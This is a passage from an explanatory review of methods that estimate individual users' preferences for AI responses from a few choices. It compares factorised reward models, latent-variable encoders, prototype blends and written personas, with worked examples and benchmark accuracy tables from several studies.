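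1. **Assign users to types.** For each type, the algorithm multiplies together the probabilities that the type's current model gives to the user's recorded choices, then multiplies the result by the type's share of the population. Dividing by the total for all types gives the probability that the user belongs to each one.
2. **Refit each type's model.** The algorithm retrains each model on everyone's choices, weighting each user's choices by the probability that the user belongs to that type. It also updates each type's share of the population to the average of these probabilities.

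Suppose there are two equally common types of user, one that picks responses with tables 73% of the time and one that picks them 27% of the time. The probability of picking the table three times out of three is 0.73³ = 0.39 for the first type and 0.27³ = 0.02 for the second, so a user who does this has a 95% chance of belonging to the first type. For a user who picks the table only twice, the chance is 73%, and that user's choices count towards the models of both types, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The general method, expectation-maximisation, alternates between refitting the models with these weights and recalculating the weights from the improved models, until little changes. It can settle on a poor solution if it starts from a bad guess.

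EM-DPO also assumes that all types of user see the same mix of prompts. This is reasonable when researchers assign prompts at random, but not on Arena or in PRISM, where people write their own.

One paper argues that comparisons of two responses aren't enough to find types of users if each user makes only one choice. Suppose half of users like heavy formatting and the other half dislike it equally strongly. Their preferences cancel out, so each response in any pair wins 50% of the time, just as it would if nobody cared about formatting.

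Choices among three responses can distinguish users with opposing tastes from indifferent users, even when choices between two cannot. Suppose half of users assign utilities of 2, 0 and −2 to responses with heavy, moderate and no formatting, and the other half assign −2, 0 and 2. Each response wins 50% of the time against either of the others. But when users choose among all three, 44% pick heavy formatting, 12% moderate and 44% none, whereas indifferent users would pick each a third of the time. Chidambaram and colleagues cite a theorem from economics that choices among three or more options reveal the whole distribution of tastes, provided that utility is a weighted sum of features, the features vary enough, and there are unlimited users whose tastes are unrelated to the responses they see.

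The proof shows only that pairs can hide some splits. A split over tables can still show up in single votes when users also care about accuracy, as in the earlier example. Several choices per person also help reveal a split. With the utilities above, two choices by the same person between heavy and moderate formatting would favour the same style 79% of the time, compared with 50% if nobody cared. The paper accepts that many varied pairs per user can work, but notes that the number needed grows with the number of features.

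The tests of EM-DPO used only simulated users. In one experiment, each user made a single choice and two of the three types had exactly opposite tastes. For those two types, accuracy averaged 58% when users chose among three responses and 53% when they chose between two. Part of this difference may arise because any choice among three responses gives more information than a choice between two. Models trained with the true types reached 77%, so EM-DPO learned only a small part of what it could have.

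In the other experiment, the researchers simulated users from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan by drawing answers from each country's polling results. A pooled model was right 73.9% of the time, EM-DPO 74.2%, and separate models for the four countries 74.8%, with each country weighted by its number of users. Knowing every user's country added less than 1 percentage point, even though country was the only thing that distinguished these users' tastes.

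### Where group labels help

Group labels are most useful for users who haven't made any choices yet, when even a gain of 1 point helps. Small groups don't need to supply much data, because a hierarchical model like that of Petrova and colleagues can also use data from everyone else.

Group labels can also help show which groups an assistant serves badly, since this requires only group averages, not predictions about individuals. If an assistant's answers satisfy 55% of one group and 45% of another, with a million users in each, the second group has 100,000 more dissatisfied people. That difference matters even though knowing a user's group hardly helps predict whether that user is dissatisfied.

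The accuracy of preference predictors can also differ between groups. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) reports how well several older open models predicted citizens' political choices. Every model was more accurate for people with a college education than for people without one. The differences by gender were less consistent, with some models better at predicting women's choices and others better at predicting men's. An overall accuracy score would not have shown the education gap. A developer who knows about the gap can collect more choices from people without a degree.

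## How can one person's preferences be estimated from a few choices?

If a group label reveals so little about a person, we can instead learn from the person's own choices. The simplest way would be to train a separate reward model for each user, but hardly anyone makes enough choices for that. The typical PRISM participant made 19 comparisons. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) found that a separate reward model needed over 500 comparisons from one simulated user to perform at its best.

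Too many explanations of a person's preferences fit only a few choices. A reward model typically condenses a response into several thousand numbers, multiplies each by a weight and adds the results to get a score. If a developer refits 4,096 such weights to ten choices by Ana, infinitely many sets of weights predict all ten correctly, but their predictions for an eleventh differ. Training produces one of these sets, but Ana's choices don't show whether it is the right one, a problem statisticians call overfitting.

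A reward model trained on many users' pooled choices has plenty of data but can't distinguish between them. Barreto and colleagues give the example of a question on which 51% of people prefer one response and 49% prefer the other. Always giving the more popular response disappoints 49% of people every time, while giving the first response 51% of the time and the second 49% of the time disappoints everyone about half the time.

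Most practical methods fall between these extremes. They use everyone's choices to learn how people differ, and the individual's choices only to estimate where that person falls on those differences.

### Shared features and personal weights

The most common approach splits the reward into a part that everyone shares and a part that belongs to the user:

r(u, x, y) = w(u) · f(x, y) = w1(u) × f1(x, y) + … + wd(u) × fd(x, y)

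Here f(x, y) is a list of d numbers, the features, that describe response y to prompt x and are the same for every user. The weights w(u) are d numbers that represent how much user u likes or dislikes each feature. As before, the Bradley-Terry rule turns the difference between two responses' scores into the probability that the user chooses one over the other.

Fradkin and colleagues' choice model has much the same form, but they picked the features by hand. Here, software learns the features from people's choices, so users don't have to explain what they like, and a feature may be something we have no name for.

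The idea comes from recommender systems. A film recommender can be described as a table with a row for each user, a column for each film, and a score in each cell. Most cells are empty, but if tastes follow a few patterns, a few numbers per user and a few per film are enough to fill in the rest. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) point out in *LoRe* that this can't work directly for text, because the table would need a column for every possible response to every possible prompt. The solution is to have a language model compute the numbers for each response from its text, which also works for responses nobody has seen.

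Training requires preference pairs labelled with an anonymous number for the person who made each choice. It adjusts the features and all the users' weights together to minimise the usual total of −log P, then freezes the features. Fitting a new user then involves only d weights. This is an ordinary logistic regression with a single best solution, which a computer can find almost instantly. The joint training is harder because it can get stuck on a poor combination of features and weights.

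Barreto and colleagues call their version a reward-feature model. They replace a language model's last layer with d outputs, one for each feature, and retrain the whole model. If d is too small, the features can't represent all the ways people differ, but if it is too large, each person in the training data may end up with their own features, which amounts to training separate models again.

Barreto and colleagues also tried taking a pooled model, which is trained without distinguishing between people, and refitting only its last layer to each new user. For simulated users, the refitted model predicted no better than the original. They conclude that a pooled model doesn't learn the features on which people differ. That is plausible, since a feature that half of people like and half dislike is of little use to a pooled model. But this method also fits a whole layer of weights to only ten choices,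 so overfitting may explain some of the failure.

LoRe (short for low-rank reward modelling) takes the 4,096 numbers that an existing pooled reward model computes for each response and learns a matrix that condenses them into a few features. Training changes only this matrix and the users' weights on those features, so it takes much less computation than retraining a language model.

LoRe also requires each user's weights to be zero or more and to add up to 1. Every user's score is then a weighted average of the same few basic scores, which keeps the weights from becoming extreme when someone has made few choices. A drawback of ruling out negative weights is that, to represent both people who like tables and people who dislike them, LoRe needs one basic score that rises when a response has a table and another that falls.

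Shenfeld and colleagues' method, PReF, addresses the difficulty of training features and weights jointly by starting from a good guess for both. It arranges the choices in a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses, entering 1 if the user picked the first response and 0 if they picked the second. Singular value decomposition then finds a few numbers for each user (the weights) and each pair (the features) that approximately reproduce the table. PReF trains a language model to compute a pair's features from its text, then refines the features and weights together. Starting from random values instead made the results vary much more between runs.

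This first step requires several people to judge the same pairs of responses, which rarely happens when people write their own prompts. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore couldn't use PRISM unchanged, so they had GPT-4o simulate its participants choosing between responses to shared prompts. Community Alignment is closer to what PReF requires, because many of its prompts have choices from several people.

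Another difficulty is that many different sets of features give identical predictions. Predictions don't change if one feature doubles and everyone's weight on it halves, or if the features are mixed and the weights are adjusted to match. PReF adds a penalty for large weights, which fixes the scale of the features but doesn't prevent mixing, so a learned feature may combine, say, length and formality in a way that is hard to interpret.

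Researchers disagree about how many features they need. Shenfeld and colleagues saw little improvement beyond six features for their simulated PRISM participants. Barreto and colleagues did well with 32, but each of their simulated users liked or disliked 13 separate qualities.

Barreto and colleagues also worked out how to divide a fixed budget of choices between people. They proved a limit on how far a model's average penalty on its training data can differ from its average penalty across all users. For m people who make n choices each, the limit depends mainly on

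(variation within users / n + variation between users) / m

Increasing n reduces only the first term, so some error remains however many choices the same few people make. The limit is lowest when every choice comes from a different person. A method that fits weights for each person still needs several choices from each, but the formula is a good reason to recruit many people rather than collect long histories from a few.

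### Fitting the weights: an example

Suppose training has produced two features that happen to be easy to name. The first is 1 for a long response and 0 for a short one. The second is 1 for a response with a table and 0 for one without. Ana is a new user whose true weights, as in the earlier example, are −0.4 for length and −0.6 for a table. The system can't observe these weights, so it starts with an estimate of zero for both.

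After each choice, the system looks for the weights that minimise

the sum of −log P over Ana's choices so far + ½ × (w1² + w2²)

The last term penalizes large weights, as in PReF. Without it, Ana's three choices below would lead to infinite weights. Weights of 1 and −2 predict all three choices correctly, and multiplying both weights by ten makes every prediction more certain, which would lower the total further.

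| Choice | Ana picks | Ana rejects | New weight on length | New weight on a table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short, no table | Long, table | −0.34 | −0.34 |
| 2 | Long, no table | Short, no table | 0.07 | −0.41 |
| 3 | Short, no table | Short, table | 0.11 | −0.69 |

Ana's first choice could mean that she dislikes length, tables or both, so the two weights fall equally. She then chooses a long response, which suggests that length wasn't the problem, so the weight on length rises. The weight on tables falls a little, even though neither response had a table, because a dislike of tables now seems a more likely explanation for her first choice. Her third choice is direct evidence that she dislikes tables.

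Suppose a fourth pair contains a long response without a table and a short one with a table. Their estimated utilities are 0.11 and −0.69, so the long response leads by 0.8 logits and the system predicts a 69% probability that Ana will pick it. With her true weights, the lead is only 0.2 logits and the probability is 55%. The system correctly predicts which response she is more likely to pick, but its probability is too high, and its estimated weights wrongly indicate that she likes length. Ana's second choice was one of the 40% between such responses that go against her usual preference.

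More choices would correct the mistake only slowly. If Ana judged 100 pairs that differed only in length, the standard error of her weight on length would still be about 0.2, which is half the weight. A few choices are enough to detect strong tastes, but not tastes as weak as Ana's.

### Choosing the next question

A system can learn faster if it picks the pairs that the user judges. PReF starts with a random pair. After each answer, it refits the weights and looks for the pair whose outcome is most uncertain given what it knows about them. If v is the difference between the two responses' features, the uncertainty is proportional to

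√(vᵀ H⁻¹ v), where H = βI + the sum of p(1 − p) v vᵀ over past choices

Here β is the strength of the penalty on large weights (1 in the example), I is the identity matrix, and p is the predicted probability of each past choice. H measures how much the system has learned about each combination of weights. A past choice adds most to H when p is close to 0.5.

After Ana's three choices, the uncertainty is 0.83 for a pair that differs only in length and 0.84 for one that differs only in having a table. It is 1.09 for a long response with a table against a short one without, and 1.27 for a long response without a table against a short one with a table. PReF would ask about the last pair, the fourth above, because its uncertainty is highest. One of Ana's earlier choices combined length and a table, but she has not yet had to choose between them.

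PReF can also have a language model write two responses that differ as much as possible where the estimate of the user's weights is least certain. In simulations, 15 well-chosen questions were as useful as more than 40 random ones. The benefit may be smaller with real people, because they would judge answers to questions they didn't ask. The formula also relies on a fixed set of features, so it can't detect that a user cares about something those features leave out.

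### Users as points in a space

The weights in a factorised reward are a list of numbers that describes a user. Other methods also use such a list but compute or interpret it differently. Researchers call the list a latent variable because they infer it and never observe it.

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, train a neural network called an encoder to turn a user's choices directly into a list of numbers, z. Their method, VPL, works in three steps:

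1. A language model converts each response the user has judged into numbers, and the encoder combines the numbers for each pair with the user's choice.
2. The encoder weighs these choices against one another and outputs a mean and a spread for each number in z. A wide spread means that the choices leave the user's preferences unclear.
3. A second network takes a value of z drawn from this distribution, together with a new response, and outputs that response's score for the user.

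Training adjusts both networks to maximise

average log P(choice given z) − KL(distribution of z given the user's choices, standard distribution)

The first term rewards correct predictions. The second, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far this user's distribution is from a standard distribution shared by all users. It discourages the encoder from giving each training user an isolated code, so that codes between those of the training users also produce sensible scores. A new user may need one of these codes.

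For a new user, VPL runs the encoder on that person's choices, without fitting any weights. Its scoring network isn't limited to weighted sums. VPL can also choose which questions to ask, by searching for the set of pairs whose answers are expected to give the most information about z. In simulated robot tasks, this halved the number of questions needed.

Poddar and colleagues acknowledge a key assumption that the choices given to the encoder represent the user without error. The retest described earlier showed that real choices contain errors. Poddar and colleagues also removed pairs on which all their simulated users agreed, so nearly every choice contained some information about the user. Ordinary chat histories contain many choices between a good response and a bad one, which reveal little about anyone's taste.

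The scores that VPL learned had very different ranges for different users. This makes it hard to train one language model to serve them all, because users with large scores dominate the training. VPL therefore replaces each response's score with the average probability that the user would prefer it to other responses in the data, which is between 0 and 1 for everyone.

Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, build on an idea from the psychologist Clyde Coombs. They represent each response as a point in a space, give each user an ideal point in it, and assume that people prefer the response closer to their ideal. In their model, a choice is more predictable when the two responses' squared distances from the user's ideal point differ more.

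With few choices per user, a user's ideal point could be almost anywhere, so PAL makes it a weighted average of K prototype points that all users share, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. Suppose the only dimension is length, from 0 to 10, with prototypes at 2 and 8. A user with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 has an ideal length of 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 8 = 3.5, and prefers a response of length 4 to one of length 1 or 9. A single weight on length couldn't represent this, because anyone who preferred 4 to 1 would also have to prefer 9 to 4.

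In a second version of PAL, the prototypes depend on the prompt, so a user's ideal response can be short for a factual question and long for a story request.

PAL's weights mean something different from the similar-looking probabilities in EM-DPO. In EM-DPO, a weight of 0.75 means there is a 75% chance that the user belongs to a particular type. PAL treats each user as a blend of types, so more data would not push the weight towards 1.

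The approach is closer to factorised rewards than the geometry suggests. If a is the user's ideal point, then

−|f − a|² = −|f|² + 2a · f − |a|²

The last term is the same for both responses, so it cancels out, leaving a part that everyone shares and a weighted sum of features, with weights that depend on the user. Bose and colleagues show that the second version of PAL is a special case of LoRe's formula. Differences in how well the two predict choices must therefore come from restrictions on the features and from training, not from a different theory of preference.

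For a new user, PAL keeps the prototypes fixed and fits only the K weights. Before the user has made any choices, it can use the average of existing users' weights. More prototypes allow finer distinctions but require more choices. In one simulation with too little data per user, a model with several prototypes predicted preferences less accurately than a model with one prototype for everybody.

### A better starting point

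In the example with Ana, the weights started at zero, and the penalty pulled them back towards it. Zero is a poor first guess if some features represent general quality, because a user with zero weights is indifferent between a good answer and nonsense. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes Meta Reward Modeling, which keeps the factorised reward but also learns the starting weights.

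Training imitates what will happen with new users. The software splits each user's choices into a small set for adaptation and a larger set for testing. It then alternates between two loops:

- **Inner loop:** Starting from the shared weights, it takes one small step towards weights that fit the user's adaptation set.
- **Outer loop:** It measures how well the adapted weights predict the test set, then changes the starting weights and the features so that users' weights will predict better after adaptation.

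In the inner loop, each choice moves the weights by

step size × (1 − P) × (features of the chosen response − features of the rejected one)

where P is the probability that the current weights gave to the choice. A surprising choice therefore moves them more than an expected one. Suppose that the typical user likes length and tables, so that the shared starting weights are 0.4 and 0.2. With a step size of 0.5, Ana's three choices move them to 0.28 and −0.40. The system has learned that she dislikes tables, but it still assumes that she likes length, as most people do.

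That assumption is right for most users and wrong for Ana. To avoid neglecting such people, Cai and colleagues give more influence in the outer loop to users whose choices the adapted weights predict badly. They multiply each user's penalty, L, by

1 / (1 + exp(−(L − τ) / γ))

where τ is a threshold and γ sets how sharply the influence rises around it. In their main experiments, they set the threshold so that about half of users are above it, and γ is 0.5. If τ is 0.6, a user with a penalty of 1.0 gets a multiplier of 0.69, and one with a penalty of 0.3 gets 0.35. When the researchers instead trained only on the worst-fitted users, training became less stable.

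A user can be hard to predict for two reasons, though. Some have unusual but consistent tastes, and giving them more influence should help the model learn features that matter to them. Others choose inconsistently, and giving them more influence makes the model fit noise. The penalty alone can't distinguish between these two kinds of user.

### Describing a user in words

A system can describe the user in words rather than with a list of numbers, and give the description to a language model that predicts the user's choices. The main difficulty is working out why someone made a choice. If Ana picks a short, friendly answer over a long, formal one, the reason could be its length, tone or content.

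SynthesizeMe, the method that Ryan and colleagues developed, guesses at reasons and tests the guesses:

1. A language model looks at a pair that the user has judged, explains which response the user might prefer and why, and makes a prediction. The software keeps the explanation only if the prediction is correct. It does this for ten random subsets of the user's choices, then keeps the set of explanations that best helps the model predict other choices by the same user.
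2. From these explanations and choices, the language model writes a persona, which is a short description of the user.
3. The software repeats the first step with the persona in the prompt, to find the past choices that are most useful as examples.

The persona and the examples then go into the prompt each time the model predicts a new choice. The instructions for writing personas matter, so Ryan and colleagues used a program to optimise them on data from other PRISM participants. The optimised instructions also worked for Arena users.

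Testing the explanations on further choices helps, but it is a weak check when a user has made only 5 to 15 choices in all. If four of those choices are used for the test, a set of explanations that is no better than a coin flip has a 1 in 16 chance of predicting all four, and the chance that at least one of ten such unrelated sets does so is 48%. A correct prediction also doesn't prove that the explanation is right, since the model may infer that the user likes brevity when the user chose the shorter answer because it was more accurate.

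Ryan and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to compare the personas with what PRISM participants had written about how they wanted an AI to behave. In its ratings, personas written by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model strongly matched their own user's statement 56% of the time and a random user's statement about 47% of the time. The personas therefore contain some information about the individual, but much of what they describe would also fit many other users.

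A single persona also can't easily represent someone who wants short answers while driving and expressive ones in a casual chat. P-GenRM, by Zhang, Lin and colleagues, generates a new persona for each prompt from a sample of the user's past choices and any stated preferences. It turns the persona into weighted criteria, such as depth or openness, and scores each response on them.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues used three stages to train a language model to estimate a user's preferences from a few choices. First, the model learned to imitate examples that OpenAI's o3 wrote and the researchers filtered. Next, it trained by reinforcement learning, earning 1 point for scoring the user's chosen response higher and up to half a point if another language model judged that its reasoning covered the user's stated preferences. It didn't see those preferences while reasoning, so it had to learn to infer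 them from past choices. In the final stage, it trained on a growing share of difficult pairs and earned points only for correct predictions.

A persona based on a few choices may still be wrong, so P-GenRM writes several and averages the scores. It also borrows from similar users. The software converts the personas of existing users into lists of numbers, groups them into 50 clusters, and finds the users most similar to the new one within the nearest cluster. It then scores the responses as those users would, and adds the two averages:

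final score = average of m scorings for the user + average of n scorings for similar users

Suppose the user's own scores average 7.5 for A and 6.0 for B, while those of similar users average 5.5 and 6.5. The totals are 13.0 for A and 12.5 for B, so P-GenRM predicts A. Averaging several personas reduces random variation between them, but it can't correct a mistake about the user that appears in all of them. Scores from similar users can help correct it, but only if those users really are similar. Accuracy fell when the researchers relied on similar users alone or used too many of them.

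### How the methods compare

The table summarises what each method assumes and requires.

| Method | What it assumes about users | Data for the shared part | Can users read and correct the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward features | They differ only in how they weigh the same features | Choices labelled by person | Only if the features have clear meanings |
| LoRe | Each person's score is an average of the same basic scores | Choices labelled by person | Only if the basic scores have clear meanings |
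| PReF | They differ only in how they weigh the same features | Several people's choices on the same pairs | Partly, because GPT-4 can suggest names for features |
| VPL | Their past choices represent them without error | Several choices per person | No |
| PAL | Each is a blend of a few prototypes | Choices labelled by person | Only if the prototypes have clear meanings |
| Meta Reward Modeling | One starting point suits everyone after a small adjustment | Enough choices per person to split in two | Only if the features have clear meanings |
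| SynthesizeMe | A short text can describe their tastes | None, apart from optional tuning of the instructions | Yes |
| P-GenRM | Their tastes depend on the situation and resemble other people's | Many users' histories and example reasoning from a strong model | Yes, but the score averages many personas |

All these methods should improve as a user makes more choices, but only up to a point. In a factorised model, more choices make the weights more precise but can't add a missing feature. A separate reward model would eventually overtake it for a user with enough data. VPL may level off sooner, because its encoder was trained on only a few choices at a time and may not make good use of more. Bose and colleagues found that the codes for users in both VPL and PAL hardly changed as they added examples, while LoRe kept improving. Shenfeld and colleagues found that VPL stopped improving after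 ten choices, while PReF didn't. In both studies, the method that kept improving was the group's own. SynthesizeMe improved steadily on Arena up to 15 choices, the most that Ryan and colleagues tested. P-GenRM puts only a random sample of past choices in the prompt, so it can't use all of a long history at once.

A method that describes users in words is the easiest for them to correct. If Ana's persona says that she dislikes tables, she can add that she wants them for comparing products. With a factorised model, someone first has to work out what the features mean. Shenfeld and colleagues gave GPT-4 the responses that scored highest and lowest on each of PReF's main dimensions and asked it to name the difference. It suggested labels such as "Informal vs. Formal", which resembled some of the traits used to create the data. If the labels are accurate, a developer could turn them into sliders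 for users. VPL offers nothing comparable, so a user who disagrees with its predictions can only make more choices and hope that the encoder responds.

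## How accurate are predictions for real people?

The best personalised models predict real people's choices between two responses with about 65 to 75% accuracy. A pooled model tested on the same pairs usually scores less than 5 percentage points lower. Researchers have twice reported gains of nearly 9 points, but one of these disappeared when another team reran the method, and the other may be due largely to a better model for judging responses rather than to personalisation. Accuracy isn't comparable across datasets, because some pairs are harder to predict than others.

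### Two studies of the same people

Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on 1,286 PRISM participants, half of them seen users and half unseen. On average, each participant supplied fewer than four choices for estimating their preferences. The second test used Reddit TL;DR, in which hired annotators chose between two summaries of a Reddit post. This dataset has 40 annotators with about 4,000 pairs each, but LoRe learned from only 100 or 150 choices by each seen annotator and 50 by each unseen one.

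Cai and colleagues later tested more methods using the same procedure. The table shows average accuracy across seen and unseen users, with 150 choices per seen annotator on TL;DR.

| Method | PRISM, Bose and colleagues | PRISM, Cai and colleagues | TL;DR, Bose and colleagues | TL;DR, Cai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 62.5% | 64.4% | 63.7% | 68.1% |
| VPL | 61.4% | 64.3% | 63.1% | 67.8% |
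| PAL | 64.9% | 61.5% | 64.1% | 66.5% |
| LoRe | 71.0% | 63.0% | 66.5% | 68.6% |
| GPO | – | 64.2% | – | 68.6% |
| SynthesizeMe with a fine-tuned reward model | – | 64.4% | – | 68.1% |
| Meta Reward Modeling | – | 64.9% | – | 69.3% |
| Meta Reward Modeling, newer response features | – | 65.3% | – | 69.7% |

On PRISM, LoRe was 8.5 points more accurate than the pooled model in the first study and 1.4 points less accurate in the second. Both teams averaged over 20 random splits, and accuracy varied by only about 1 point between splits, so an unlucky split can't explain the difference. The two pooled models also scored within 2 points of each other, which suggests that the test pairs were similar. The most likely cause is that the teams trained LoRe differently. Both teams had an interest in the result, since Bose and colleagues invented LoRe and Cai and colleagues were promoting a rival method.

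The lower figure seems more plausible. Four choices reveal little about a person, and no method in the second study beat the pooled model on PRISM by even 1 point. In the study of PRISM ratings described earlier, Chen, Zheng and Zhu also found almost no gain from personal information.

On TL;DR, part of LoRe's original lead came from comparing it with a weak pooled model. With 100 choices per seen annotator, Bose and colleagues' pooled model scored 60.0% and LoRe scored 65.6%. With 150 choices, the pooled model's score rose to 63.7%, which halved LoRe's lead. Cai and colleagues' pooled model scored 67.8% with 100 choices, higher than LoRe scored in either of the original tests.

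Cai and colleagues' method, Meta Reward Modeling, has a small but fairly consistent lead. The last row of the table overstates it, because that version of the method used features from a newer reward model and the pooled baseline didn't. With the older features, the lead is 0.5 points on PRISM and 1.2 on TL;DR. A personalised model could gain 0.5 points by changing the pooled baseline's prediction on 5% of pairs and being right on 55% of those.

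### Harder pairs from Arena and PRISM

PersonalRewardBench, the benchmark that Ryan and colleagues built, has 131 Arena users and about 720 PRISM users. It keeps only pairs on which language models disagreed, so its PRISM results don't belong in the table above. Zhang, Lin and colleagues reran its main methods and added P-GenRM. These are the results for models based on Llama 3.1 8B:

| Method | Arena, Ryan and colleagues | Arena, Zhang, Lin and colleagues | PRISM, Ryan and colleagues | PRISM, Zhang, Lin and colleagues |
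|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama without user information | 53.7% | 56.4% | 52.8% | 52.0% |
| Pooled model | 68.3% | 67.2% | 64.3% | 63.3% |
| GPO | 56.7% | 57.9% | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| VPL | 54.9% | 58.1% | 58.2% | 58.3% |
| PAL | 56.7% | 57.3% | 54.2% | 56.7% |
| SynthesizeMe with a fine-tuned reward model | 69.7% | 69.8% | 62.7% | 62.8% |
| P-GenRM, one scoring | – | 72.7% | – | 65.3% |
| P-GenRM, 16 scorings plus 8 from similar users | – | 75.9% | – | 68.1% |

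GPO, VPL and PAL score 5 to 13 points lower than the pooled model here, but at most 3 points lower in Cai and colleagues' study. This is probably because the pooled model had more training data than the other methods here, whereas Cai and colleagues trained all methods on data from the same users.

In Ryan and colleagues' test, SynthesizeMe raised the pooled model's accuracy by 1.4 points on Arena and lowered it by about the same amount on PRISM. The published percentages are consistent with an Arena test set of 284 pairs, so the gain is four pairs. Ryan and colleagues note that such gains are within the margin of error, and they recommend SynthesizeMe mainly for language models that judge responses without fine-tuning.

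P-GenRM has the best results. With a single scoring, it leads the pooled model by 5.5 points on Arena and 2.0 on PRISM, each about two standard errors or slightly more. Averaging many scorings raises the leads to 8.7 and 4.8 points. The averaged version is the best of nine combinations that Zhang, Lin and colleagues tried on the benchmark, which inflates its leads somewhat, but its PRISM lead is too large to be luck.

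It is less clear how much of P-GenRM's lead over the pooled model comes from information about the user. Unlike the pooled model, P-GenRM writes out its reasoning before it scores a response. Better reasoning and averaging several scores could both improve predictions even for an average user. A direct test would be to give P-GenRM a random other user's history and measure how far its accuracy falls.

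The closest comparison uses OpenAI's o3 without further training. When o3 was given information about the user and instructions to turn it into weighted criteria, its accuracy rose from 64.5% to 69.1% on Arena and from 56.3% to 63.9% on PRISM. This suggests that user information helps, although writing out criteria might have raised accuracy on its own.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues also checked whether the PRISM result depended on a few large clusters of similar users. When they gave every cluster equal weight, P-GenRM's accuracy was almost unchanged at 65.2%. A pooled model based on the larger Llama 70B scored 60.6% on this measure, down from 63.4% on the ordinary average.

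### How accuracy grows with more choices

Ryan and colleagues varied the number of past Arena choices that SynthesizeMe could use from 2 to 15, with Llama 70B as the judge. Each additional choice raised accuracy by about 0.8 percentage points. With five choices, SynthesizeMe beat the same model without user information, which scored 56.7%. At that rate, 15 choices would give about 65%, below the pooled reward model's 71.5%. The increase may also be partly due to changes in the sample, since the result for each number of choices includes only users with at least that many, and very active users may be easier to predict.

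P-GenRM's accuracy on Arena was 59.8% with one past choice, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. With one or two choices, it was less accurate than the pooled model. Zhang, Lin and colleagues suggest that it takes at least three choices to show a consistent pattern. But a third choice is unlikely to add 8 points of accuracy just by providing more information about the user if a fourth adds none. The researchers trained P-GenRM separately for each number of choices, so differences in training may explain some of the increase from two choices to three.

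Personalisation can also reduce accuracy when there is little training data. Dong and colleagues trained models on 1,000, 10,000 and 35,000 TL;DR choices. The pooled model's accuracy was 59%, 60% and 64%. A model that learned a separate code for each annotator scored 57%, 66% and 68%, so it was less accurate than the pooled model only with 1,000 choices. Separate reward models for each annotator scored 56%, 61% and 62%, so they were more accurate than the pooled model only with 10,000 choices.

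### Eight methods on three datasets

Dong and colleagues' full comparison covers eight methods, including two that don't personalise. Of their three datasets, only TL;DR contains human choices, and the other two have simulated users. From TL;DR, they used the five annotators who had judged the most pairs.

The simulated users in P-SOUPS have opposite preferences on expertise, informativeness and style. For example, one might want an expert-level answer and another a beginner-level one. A language model wrote the responses to fit different combinations of these preferences. Dong and colleagues used six of these users. Their third dataset, PersonalLLM, had eight users, each a reward model that others had already trained.

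| Method | P-SOUPS (simulated) | PersonalLLM (simulated) | TL;DR (human) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model, no further training | 51% | 62% | 65% |
| Language model shown three of the user's similar past choices | 48% | 51% | 49% |
| Pooled model | 49% | 74% | 64% |
| Pooled model with the user's ID in the prompt | 50% | 72% | 61% |
| VPL | 62% | 74% | 64% |
| GPO | 51% | 81% | 59% |
| Separate reward model for each user | 80% | 86% | 62% |
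| Reward model with a learned code for each user | 86% | 88% | 68% |

Dong and colleagues report that the choice of method can change accuracy by 36 points when users strongly disagree. That figure comes from P-SOUPS, where the pooled model did no better than chance because users' opposite preferences cancelled out. On human choices, the best method beat the pooled model by 4 points and the existing reward model by only 3.

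Dong and colleagues also tested whether training a reward model on users' preferences damages its other abilities. They used RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model scores safe responses above unsafe ones and correct reasoning above mistakes. They report losses of up to 20% on safety and reasoning, which they call a "personalization tax".

Their detailed results don't support that name. The reward model they started from scored 92% on safety and 84% on reasoning. After training on P-SOUPS, the separate models for each user averaged 82% and 77%, while the pooled model fell to 70% and 58%. The pooled model also lost more on PersonalLLM, and on TL;DR it lost 5 points on safety while the separate models lost nothing. So training on these preferences seems to cause the losses, especially when the preferences conflict, and training separate models reduced them. The separate models' 10-point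 loss on safety after training on P-SOUPS would still be a serious problem for a developer.

### The room for personalisation

Dong and colleagues propose a way to estimate in advance how much personalisation could help:

room for personalisation = users' own consistency − accuracy of the pooled model

If users' inconsistency limits any predictor to 80% accuracy, for example, and a pooled model scores 64%, a better predictor could gain at most 16 points. The limit used here should be the noise ceiling rather than the rate at which people repeat their choices, which is lower.

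Simulated users are perfectly consistent, so the ceiling on prediction accuracy for them is 100%. Nobody measured the consistency of the TL;DR annotators. Dong and colleagues guess that it is no higher than 0.9, based on a reliability standard for questionnaires. Reliability isn't the same as a ceiling on accuracy, but the table uses 90% as the annotators' ceiling for illustration. The last column gives the range across users of how often a user's choice matched the majority's.

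| Dataset | Ceiling | Pooled model | Room | Gain from the best method | Agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 100% | 49% | 51 points | 37 points | 51–59% |
| PersonalLLM | 100% | 74% | 26 points | 14 points | 33–93% |
| TL;DR | 90% (assumed) | 64% | 26 points | 4 points | 81–87% |

PersonalLLM and TL;DR have the same room for improvement by this measure, but personalisation gained more than three times as much on PersonalLLM. The formula counts all the pooled model's errors, including those unrelated to differences between users. On TL;DR, a model that always picked the summary most annotators preferred would be right about 84% of the time. A better pooled model could therefore raise accuracy from 64% to 84%, and only the last 6 points would require knowing the individual annotator's preferences. On P-SOUPS, always picking the majority's choice would be right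 only about 55% of the time, so nearly all the room for improvement depends on knowing the user's preferences.

This split is approximate because each annotator's own vote counts towards the majority, which makes agreement look higher than it is. Still, it explains why a low pooled score isn't enough to show that personalisation will help. The score could be low because users disagree or because the model is bad at judging summaries.

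### Why simulated users are easier to predict

*PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2024) describes how to create any number of simulated users from ten existing reward models. Each user has their own set of weights, and their score for a response is the weighted sum of the ten models' scores. One setting controls how much users disagree, ranging from each user following a single reward model to all users being nearly alike. In Dong and colleagues' version, the eight users are the reward models themselves.

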